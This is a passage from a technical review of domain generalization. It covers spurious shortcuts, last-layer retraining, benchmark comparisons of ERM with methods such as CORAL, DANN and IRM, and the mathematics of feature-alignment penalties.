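Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that their classifier has the lowest possible worst-case risk under certain assumptions. They assume that the unseen domain can differ without limit in directions where the source domains' means already vary, but only to a limited extent in new directions. They also assume that the adjusted features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, which fails when a shortcut reverses. In the two-cue example, both cues have mean 0 in every domain, so the requirement in the fourth step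 removes nothing. With squared loss, domain-adjusted regression weights the cues 1 to 1.36, so it relies on the shortcut slightly more than ERM, which weights them 1 to 1.2. It misclassifies 58% of the unseen data.

### Retraining the last layer when the shortcut is known

A cleaner way to test whether the invariant cue survives is to fit the classifier to data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) did this with Waterbirds and with CelebA, a collection of portraits. The task on CelebA is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut, because blond men make up only 1% of the images.

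They first trained the whole network with ERM on the unbalanced data. They then replaced its last layer with one fitted to held-out images with equal numbers of each combination of class and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. To make the result more stable, they fitted the layer to ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that can remove unnecessary features from the classifier.

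The table compares the result with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever combination currently has the highest loss. Mean accuracy weights each combination by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst combination | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst combination | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
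| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| ERM, last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network against the shortcut. Mean accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the model no longer used a cue that usually helps.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain gray background, which removed the shortcut. A network whose training backgrounds matched the bird 95% of the time scored 73.8% on the worst combination of bird type and background in ordinary images, and 93.7% on the worse of the two bird types on gray. When the training backgrounds always matched, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on gray backgrounds scored 95.5% on gray. So even the network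 that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background could recognize birds on gray almost as well as one trained only on gray.

### What Izmailov and colleagues found

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), which Yeom and colleagues cite on shortcuts, tests how well a linear classifier can recover each cue from the features. The main result favors the view that the fault lies in the classifier, though the main experiments do not measure a distance between domains.

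Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with ERM, group DRO and two methods that reweight the training examples, then retrained the last layer of each on balanced data. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the specialized methods beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after retraining, so their advantage came almost entirely from the weights in the last layer.

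Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay did about 5 points worse on the worst combination than ERM with the best setting, but it did best of all after retraining. The penalty had reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut without improving the features.

A comparison in the same paper bears on whether ERM strengthens the shortcut in the features. Izmailov and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict the *shortcut* from the features of many pretrained networks, before and after training the networks on the new data with ERM. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict in many of the networks after training. There was no consistent trend on Waterbirds or on a collection of satellite images.

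If ERM widens the gap between domains by making the features carry more of the shortcut, the shortcut should become easier to recover. The comparison is not conclusive, because the gap can grow while a classifier's accuracy stays the same. Still, the evidence does not suggest that the gap grew, and on CelebA it suggests that the gap shrank.

### Whether pretraining supplied the good features

All of these Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so ERM may have contributed little to their features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by fitting only the last layer of a pretrained network to balanced data. A ResNet-50 whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with 92.9% when they had been. For a larger network with more pretraining, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary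 measure of how well a method learns features.

This weakens the claim that ERM *learns* the invariant cue on Waterbirds, although the cue evidently survives training. On the other datasets, training improved the features of every network tested. On CelebA, the best pretrained features gave 88.3% without further training, and the best trained ones gave 92.2%. Rosenfeld and colleagues' comparison with untrained features also suggests ERM adds something useful, but their networks started from pretrained weights too.

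Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed one of two harder classes, which determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a retrained last layer could recover the harder cue almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone.

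When the digit in the top half matched the bottom half in every training image, the networks scored zero on images where the two halves disagreed. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed another handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck.

When the shortcut is perfect, high accuracy after retraining the last layer can be misleading. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to distinguish the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.1% for clothing, even though the earlier layers had never trained on clothing, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Networks trained on both halves with a perfect shortcut did about equally well on these two tasks, so they may have learned nothing specific about the harder cue. But for two pairs of handwritten digits, the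 networks trained on both halves reached 99%, compared with about 92% for the control.

In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, long training made the classifier worse but did not erase the invariant cue from the features. Training length had a relatively small effect on accuracy once the last layer was refitted. On several datasets, group DRO and the reweighting methods became less accurate on the worst combination late in training, but retraining the last layer brought the late networks level with the earlier ones.

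The features can still limit performance. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, an ImageNet network chose the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the network's last layer on images with the original texture removed. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%. The features were also the main limit for Galstyan and colleagues' better networks on the hospital data.

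### Good transfer despite a large mismatch

Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds cut the error on the worst combination of bird and background from 25.1% to 7.1%. The features and the distances between them did not change, so class-conditional mismatch cannot explain the drop. A model can therefore transfer well despite a large mismatch if its features include the invariant cue and its classifier relies on that cue.

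The repair depends on data that domain generalization doesn't provide. Kirichenko and colleagues needed to know the shortcut and to have examples in which it misleads, which make up 240 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that competing methods also use such labeled examples, at least to tune their settings, and that fitting a classifier to them is a better use. That reply holds for known shortcuts, but for PACS or TerraIncognita, where nobody has listed the shortcuts and the test domain is unavailable, there may be no way to build the balanced set.

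Keeping the shortcut in the features can even help if *unlabeled* data from the new domain is available. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes labeling that data provisionally with a classifier based on the invariant cue, then using those labels to learn how the shortcut relates to the label in the new domain. This works if the two cues are independent given the true label, as they are in ColoredMNIST.

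In its third domain, a classifier based on the digit is right 75% of the time, and color matches the true label 10% of the time. Color therefore matches the provisional label, which is based on the digit, in $0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.90=30\%$ of the images. Anyone who knows that the provisional labels are 75% accurate can use the 30% to solve for the 10%. Predicting the opposite of what color suggests gives 90% accuracy, 15 points more than using the digit alone. A network that had removed color to make its features more similar across domains could not make this gain.

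An alignment penalty is most attractive when only source data is available, because a classifier can't rely on a shortcut that the features no longer contain. But in that setting, neither an alignment penalty nor domain-adjusted regression uses direct evidence about the unseen domain.

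## How plain training fares on benchmarks

If shortcuts make ERM transfer badly, methods designed to avoid them should beat it on unseen domains. Large comparisons have mostly found small differences. The implications for shortcuts depend on the data and on how the researchers chose the final model.

### ERM under equal conditions

By 2020 new methods for domain generalization appeared every year, but each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning. Some papers did not explain how their settings were chosen, so the choice might have relied on test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove the differences between papers. Its first release compared ERM with eight specialized methods on seven datasets. Five are collections of photographs and drawings: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. The other two contain handwritten digits. They are ColoredMNIST and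 Rotated MNIST, and in Rotated MNIST each domain shows the digits turned by a different angle.

For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They then repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They chose among the 20 candidates in three ways:

- *Source validation* sets aside a fifth of each source domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on that data.
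- *Cross-validation* holds out each source domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out sources, and retrains on all of them.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on labeled data from the unseen domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the last rule a valid benchmark, because it needs labels that are unavailable in domain generalization. It does give an idea of how much choosing better settings could help.

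The table gives accuracy on unseen domains under source validation. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the source domains' features, and DANN trains features so that a second network cannot predict the domain from them.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 78.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
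| TerraIncognita | 47.2% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 41.8% | 38.4% | 35.7% |
| Average of the five | 63.8% | 64.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

At least one method outscored ERM on each of these five collections, but the top method varied from one collection to another, and none beat ERM's average over all seven datasets by more than a point. ERM also beat the best previously published results, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS.

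Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation. For the five collections, augmentation meant cropping and flipping the training images at random, changing their colors, and turning a tenth of them gray. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network trained on images of the same dog in many colors learns to ignore the color. So DomainBed's ERM already includes a partial remedy for some shortcuts, and its scores don't measure how well a network would do if trained to minimize the average loss on unaltered images.

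The choice of settings sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. On TerraIncognita, test-domain validation raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. That 5.5-point gain is larger than the 3.2-point gap between the best and worst of the nine methods under source validation. Some ERM networks evidently transferred better than others, and selecting networks by source accuracy did not find the better ones.

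### Equal scores on ColoredMNIST

On ColoredMNIST the same comparison comes out differently under each rule.

| Rule for choosing the network | ERM | CORAL | DANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| Cross-validation | 34.2% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 70.2% |

Each score is an average over three held-out domains. Suppose a network follows whichever cue is better in its pooled sources. When the first or second domain is held out, it uses the digit and scores 75%. When the third is held out, it uses color and scores 10%. These three results average 53.3%. Under source validation, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, so they very probably all relied on color when the third domain was held out. A network that always used the digit would have averaged 75%.

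Methods can therefore score the same because they share a shortcut. Choosing the network by validating on held-out source data contributes to this. When the first two domains are the sources, color also predicts the held-out labels better than the digit does, so a network that had learned to ignore color would be rejected. IRM's advantage appears only when the network is chosen using labels from the test domain.

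Cross-validation does even worse, probably because it favors networks that have learned very little. When the first domain is held out, cross-validation trains on the second domain and tests on the third, then does the reverse. Color has opposite meanings in these two domains, so a network that has learned it well is right at most 20% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time. A method that guesses when the first or second domain is held out and follows color when the third is held out would average 36.7%, close to ERM's 34.2%.

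If PACS or TerraIncognita contain shortcuts that work in all the source domains, source validation would favor networks that use them too. But source validation alone doesn't explain why the specialized methods don't clearly outperform ERM on the five collections. With test-domain validation, ERM averages 65.3% on them, CORAL 65.6%, DANN 64.2% and IRM 63.2%. Either these methods don't remove the shortcuts in those images, or shortcuts are not the main source of error.

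### Low scores without a shortcut

ERM's accuracy on PACS varies widely with the held-out style. In DomainBed it was 97.8% for photos, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. The lower scores may reflect shortcuts, but cartoons may also lack the detail that identifies an animal in a photo. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic images to classify cartoons.

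WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets, covers shifts that occur in real applications such as satellite imaging and tissue analysis. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) say its results show substantial performance gaps on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on artificial ones. One WILDS dataset illustrates how a gap can arise without a shortcut. The task is to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text, and each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people.

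*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scores from the official leaderboard. Average accuracy was 72.0% for ERM, 71.1% for CORAL and 70.3% for IRM. WILDS ranks methods by the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which was 54.2% for ERM, 52.9% for CORAL and 52.4% for IRM. All three methods therefore do much worse for some new reviewers than for others. A network may have learned uses of words that are particular to some reviewers, but reviewers also have different standards. One gives five stars to a product that "works fine", while another gives it three.

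Zhu and colleagues call this situation *posterior drift*, meaning that the best label for the same input depends on the domain. They derive a minimum cost for ignoring the domain. Suppose the classifier receives a description of the domain, such as other reviews by the same person. Suppose also that, for every input and description, the most likely label is ahead of the runner-up by a probability of at least $\gamma$. Finally, let $\epsilon$ be the least probability that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input call for different labels. Then

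$$R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{DI}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2},$$

where $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ is the lowest error rate possible without the description and $R^*_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest with it. If $\gamma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.4$, ignoring the domain costs at least 10 percentage points. ERM pays this cost even if it uses no shortcut, and so does every alignment method whose classifier sees only the input.

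Zhu and colleagues trained language models to predict how individual annotators would rate the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Annotators often disagreed about the same sentence. Plain training (ERM) was right 49.1% of the time, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. When they added the annotator's demographic profile to the input and trained with ERM again, accuracy rose to 90.5%. This jump is surprisingly large, since D3G, which also uses such profiles, reached only 54.2%. On the Amazon reviews, where they added 20 other reviews by the same person, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Even the smaller gain illustrates that ERM can score poorly because the input lacks information, which a penalty on feature distances can't supply.

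### New inputs and changed correlations

DomainBed's averages combine datasets that differ in what changes between training and test. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues separate and measure two kinds of change. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only the training data or only the test data, such as a drawing style missing from the training data. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label, such as color in ColoredMNIST.

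Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, and let $z$ range over features that do not determine the label. $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one distribution, and $T$ those that occur in both. The two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the weight of features that are rare in either set. The definitions assume that each class is equally common in both sets, which researchers can arrange by reweighting the examples.

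When $z$ is color and the third domain of ColoredMNIST is unseen, red and green each make up half of the training and test sets, so there is no diversity shift. The probability of label 1 falls from 0.85 to 0.10 for red and rises by the same amount for green. The correlation shift is therefore 0.75, which equals the class-conditional Wasserstein distance for a network whose only feature is color. If instead all the test images are sketches and none of the training images are, style alone gives a diversity shift of 1.

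In real images nobody knows the right $z$, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from data:

1. They train a network to tell whether an example comes from the training or the test set. Its last part also receives the label, so the network has a reason to keep features whose relation to the label differs.
2. They estimate how densely each set's examples fill the resulting feature space.
3. They count regions where one of the densities is close to zero toward diversity shift, and the rest toward correlation shift.
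4. They approximate the two integrals by sampling.

The procedure needs labels from the test domain, so researchers can use it to describe a benchmark but not to guide training. On ColoredMNIST with one training domain, Ye and colleagues varied how strongly color and label were linked at test time. The estimated correlation shift was 0.67 when the link was reversed and fell to 0 as the training and test sets became alike. When they colored the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

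PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and the Camelyon17 hospital images from WILDS have mainly diversity shift. ColoredMNIST, a modified version of the CelebA portraits, and NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles in different contexts, have mainly correlation shift. Ye and colleagues also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose images look much the same to people.

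A dataset with little correlation shift can still contain shortcuts. If a camera trap stands in a place unlike any in the training data, its background counts toward diversity shift, but the network may still have learned to recognize animals by their backgrounds and may make mistakes because this one is new. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues gave the test digits a new color, the estimated correlation shift fell even though the link between red or green and the label was still reversed.

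They then compared ERM with 15 other methods, using the smaller ResNet-18 on every dataset except ColoredMNIST. The table includes ERM, the three methods from the DomainBed comparison, and three others. MMD matches feature distributions, VREx penalizes differences in risk between source domains, and RSC suppresses the dominant features during training so the network has to use others.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Camelyon17 | ColoredMNIST | CelebA | NICO |
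|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| CORAL | 81.6% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.2% | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% |
| DANN | 81.1% | 62.9% | 39.5% | 94.9% | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 63.0% | 42.0% | 95.0% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| MMD | 81.7% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.9% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| VREx | 81.8% | 63.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
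| RSC | 82.8% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 94.9% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every dataset on which it scored above ERM's margin of error and subtracted a point for every dataset on which it scored below. By this count, RSC, MMD and SagNet beat ERM on the diversity datasets, VREx and group DRO beat it on the correlation datasets, and no method beat it on both. Ye and colleagues suggest that ERM is hard to beat because most methods help with only one kind of shift.

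The evidence that some methods suit diversity shift and others suit correlation shift is weak. MMD's place on the diversity side is based on gains of 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets, but it lost 4.3 points on TerraIncognita, and its average on that side is lower than ERM's. In DomainBed, with a larger network, MMD had the best TerraIncognita score, 2.1 points above ERM. VREx and group DRO lead on the correlation side only because of ColoredMNIST, where Ye and colleagues used test-domain labels to choose the networks because high source accuracy often goes with low test accuracy when a shortcut reverses. On CelebA and NICO, no method beat ERM by a large margin. Success on ColoredMNIST is therefore little evidence that a method will help with the shortcuts in natural images.

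### How far the ERM baseline has moved

Researchers still use DomainBed, and a few newer methods do better on it than those in its first release. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) lists averages on the five collections of 66.9% for SWAD and 65.9% for MIRO. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. Neither method works by pulling the source domains' features together.

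Their own ERM networks averaged 65.7%, compared with 63.8% in DomainBed's original table. Most of the increase came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy was 7 points higher. The higher average reduces SWAD's lead over ERM from 3.1 points to 1.2, so comparing a new method with the old ERM scores can greatly overstate progress.

Sazdar and colleagues also tested a way of removing shortcuts after training. They froze an ERM network and learned which weights to delete, favoring those that training on different source domains would move in opposite directions. They take such weights to encode domain-specific cues. Deleting 40% of the weights raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.8% on PACS and from 67.7% to 69.9% on Office-Home, but lowered it from 54.2% to 51.1% on TerraIncognita. If the deleted weights mainly encoded backgrounds, accuracy should have risen on TerraIncognita too. Sazdar and colleagues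 suggest that the network has little spare capacity on that dataset.

### Large pretrained networks

Better pretraining has changed PACS scores far more than any of these methods has. Zhu and colleagues froze networks that others had pretrained on very large image collections, then trained only a linear classifier on their features, using three of the PACS styles. CLIP learned its features by matching images with text, and the DINO networks learned theirs from images without labels. The table gives ERM's average accuracy on the fourth style.

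| Pretrained network | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 95.4% |

With the large CLIP network, ERM made about a tenth as many errors as DomainBed's ERM and matched PromptStyler, the best specialized method that Zhu and colleagues list. Any shortcuts the linear classifier still used could account for an error of at most 1.4% on PACS with these features. Because the features were frozen, this result doesn't show whether ERM pushes domains apart when it trains the feature extractor.

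Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why ERM is hard to beat on datasets like PACS. A single rule can label photos, paintings and sketches correctly, so information about the style can't improve the best possible classifier. In their experiments, adding a description of the style to the input improved the small networks by 0.4 to 1.6 points and the large ones by at most 0.8. However, the theorem applies to the best classifier for the whole population of domains. It doesn't guarantee that ERM will find that classifier from three styles, so ERM could still fail on a fourth that looks completely different.

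Another explanation is that the pretrained model had already seen the fourth style. According to Sazdar and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that the success of large pretrained models on such tasks is often an illusion caused by data contamination. CLIP's training images come from the web, which has many sketches and cartoons, and some of the PACS images come from Google Images. Although the linear classifier has seen no sketches in these tests, its features may come from a network that has seen many.

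Contamination can mean that the pretraining data included the test images or only other images in the same style. If it included the test images, the score partly measures memorization. If it included only similar images, the network may have learned something general about sketches, but the score still doesn't measure transfer to an unseen style. DomainBed has a milder version of this problem because its ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet's photographs. Of the held-out PACS styles, it did best on photos.

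### The multimodal benchmark of 2026

Dong and colleagues repeated the DomainBed comparison for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to test ERM against eight specialized methods on six datasets, using source validation and equal tuning. The datasets are EPIC-Kitchens; HAC, in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions; HUST Motor, which has recordings of motors running under four conditions, for fault diagnosis; and three collections of videos in which people express opinions. The table compares ERM with the best specialized method on each task and with a reference network trained on the target domain.

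| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAC, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| HUST Motor, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That description fits the sentiment task and HAC, where the 2-point lead is comparable to the variation between random seeds. It fits the kitchen and motor tasks less well, since the best method closes 45% and 28% of the gap in score between ERM and the reference network, respectively. But different methods won on these two tasks, and MBCD, which won on the kitchen task, scored below ERM on the motor task. MBCD's lead on the kitchen task also shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7 when Dong and colleagues switched to transformer networks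 for video and sound. JAT, which trains features to make the domain hard to identify, much as DANN does, beat ERM on all four tasks in the table, though by only 0.5 to 3.2 points.

Adding source domains helped more than changing the method. When Dong and colleagues trained ERM on all available source domains instead of one, its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the kitchen data, 7.4 on HAC and 27.3 on the motor data. More varied sources may weaken shortcuts, but they also add data and make it more likely that one source resembles the unseen domain.

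They also tested CLIP and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL without training them on any of the source domains. On HAC, the largest CLIP network scored 91.1%, far above the best specialized method and close to the reference network. On the kitchen task, it scored 33.0% and the better of two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 39.7%, both well below ERM's 59.8%. This pattern is consistent with web-scale pretraining helping mainly with styles common on the web. But the kitchen task also requires finer distinctions between actions. Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

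In a few of their tests, Dong and colleagues came closer to checking for a shortcut by removing one kind of input from a trained network. When humans were the unseen domain on HAC, removing the sound raised ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 78.9%, so relying on sound had apparently hurt accuracy there, as a shortcut would. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points when animals were the unseen domain and by 5.7 points when cartoons were.

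In the sentiment task, Dong and colleagues trained networks on the opinion collection CMU-MOSI and tested them on the Chinese collection CH-SIMS. Removing the text raised ERM's accuracy from 62.8% to 65.9%, and none of the other methods lost accuracy. The text probably became misleading because the language had changed. Words are a good cue to sentiment within either language, but a network that can't process Chinese text would fail on CH-SIMS's words even if it had learned no shortcut in English.

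## How alignment penalties work

The benchmark tables rank alignment penalties by accuracy but do not show what each penalty changes in a network. All of these methods add a measure of mismatch to the classification loss. Let $R_k$ be the risk on source domain $k$, and let $M(a,b)$ measure how far apart the features of domains $a$ and $b$ are. With $K$ source domains, training then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k+\lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}M(a,b).$$

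The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily a mismatch is penalized. It is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. At $\lambda=0$ the objective is ERM with equally weighted domains. Increasing $\lambda$ brings the source domains closer together but lowers source accuracy. The methods differ in their choice of $M$, which determines whether they reduce marginal or class-conditional mismatch.

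The mismatch penalty only works alongside the classification loss. Sun and Saenko (2016) point out in *Deep CORAL* that a network trained on the penalty alone could map every image to a single point, which makes the penalty zero but leaves a classifier no way to tell the classes apart.

### Penalties that ignore the labels

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices. If the network computes $d$ features, and $C_a$ and $C_b$ are their covariance matrices in two domains, the penalty is

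$$M_{\text{CORAL}}(a,b)=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_a-C_b\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of images from each domain and compute their features.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of each batch.
3. Subtract one matrix from the other, square every entry and add up the results.
4. Scale this sum as in the formula, multiply it by $\lambda$, add it to the classification loss, and update the weights.

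Sun and Saenko designed the penalty for domain adaptation, so one of their two domains is the unlabeled target. In domain generalization, the same formula compares pairs of source domains. The version in DomainBed also penalizes differences between the domains' means.

Sun and Saenko tested the penalty on a collection of office objects in 31 categories and three domains. Averaged over the six source-target pairs, accuracy was 72.1% with the penalty and 70.1% without it. For one pair, they also tracked the CORAL distance while training *without* the penalty. It grew to at least 100 times the distance in the network trained with the penalty. They attribute this to overfitting to the source domain.

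Here, a distance to a target domain was directly observed to grow under ordinary training, as Yeom and colleagues claim it does. But Sun and Saenko measured it on the scores of the last layer, whose weights start close to zero. The covariances of the scores therefore start close to zero too, and the distance can easily grow as the layer learns to classify. Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies the CORAL distance by $c^4$, so making the scores 3.2 times larger would alone increase the distance a hundredfold. The distance also ignores labels, so it can't show whether the class-conditional mismatch grew.

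By the same arithmetic, a network can lower the penalty without aligning anything. Shrinking the features to a tenth of their size, and increasing the classifier's weights tenfold to compensate, cuts a CORAL penalty on the features to a ten-thousandth. Normalizing the features prevents this. Applying the penalty to the final scores instead limits it, because the classification loss depends on the scores' size.

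CORAL ignores any difference that leaves the covariances unchanged, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. Suppose a feature is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability in one domain and follows a standard normal distribution in another. Both have variance 1, so the CORAL distance is zero.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect such a difference. It uses a *kernel*, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from one domain, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. The squared discrepancy, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives it, is

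$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y').$$

The three terms cancel if the two distributions are the same, because a pair from different domains is then as similar on average as a pair from one domain. With a Gaussian kernel, they cancel only in that case. For the two distributions above, $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 0.04 at $\sigma=1$. The formula in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) can estimate it during training. It adds the kernel's averages over all pairs of different examples within each batch, then subtracts twice its average over pairs from different batches.

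The kernel determines what the penalty responds to. With $k(x,y)=x^\top y$, the MMD is the distance between the two means. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD also depends on the width $\sigma$. If all features are at 0 in one domain and at 1 in the other, $\text{MMD}^2$ is 0.79 at $\sigma=1$. Moving the second domain to 10 increases the Wasserstein distance tenfold, but $\text{MMD}^2$ rises only to 2, its maximum. The penalty is almost flat there, so its gradient does little to bring the domains together. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the median distance between pairs of examples, which grows with the features and so also removes the problem of scale.

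DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, replaces the formula with a second classifier. The label classifier predicts the class from the features, and the domain classifier predicts the domain from the same features. Let $L_y$ and $L_d$ be their losses, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The domain classifier learns in the usual way to lower $L_d$, while the feature extractor's weights change so as to lower $L_y$ and *raise* $L_d$:

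$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass, so standard software can train all three parts together. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), training converges to a saddle point, where neither side can improve by changing only its own weights. With two equally large domains and an ideal domain classifier, $L_d$ equals $\log 2$ minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Raising $L_d$ therefore brings the feature distributions closer together.

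Training a separate domain classifier for every pair of domains takes much more computation as the number of domains grows. Ten domains would need 45 classifiers. Albuquerque and colleagues instead train one classifier per domain to separate that domain from all the others, so ten domains need ten classifiers.

In these forms, CORAL, MMD and DANN reduce only differences between domains in the marginal distribution of features. Color has nearly the same marginal distribution in every ColoredMNIST domain, so all three penalties are close to zero for a network whose only feature is color.

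In the two-cue example, a feature's marginal distributions can match perfectly across the source domains even though the classes are swapped. The invariant cue $x_1$ has mean 1 for label $+1$, and the shortcut $x_2$ has mean 2 in one source domain and 1 in the other. The feature $x_1-\tfrac23x_2$ then has mean $-\tfrac13$ for label $+1$ in the first source and $\tfrac13$ in the second. The means for label $-1$ are the reverse, and the spread is the same, so the two marginal distributions are identical. Only the classification loss keeps the network from learning this feature.

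### Penalties that compare class by class

The source images have labels, so a method can apply the same measures within each class and average the results:

$$M_{\text{class}}(a,b)=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}M(P_{a,c},P_{b,c}).$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $P_{a,c}$ is the distribution of class $c$'s features in domain $a$. This penalty reduces class-conditional mismatch. One motive for it is the criticism, reported in *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), that a single domain classifier aligns the domains as a whole and ignores the separate clusters within them. Albuquerque and colleagues describe CIDDG, which gives each class its own domain classifier. CDANN, a variant of DANN, has one domain classifier but also gives it class information.

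Splitting the data by class leaves fewer examples for each comparison. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a batch of 24 images from one domain leaves out at least 41 of them.

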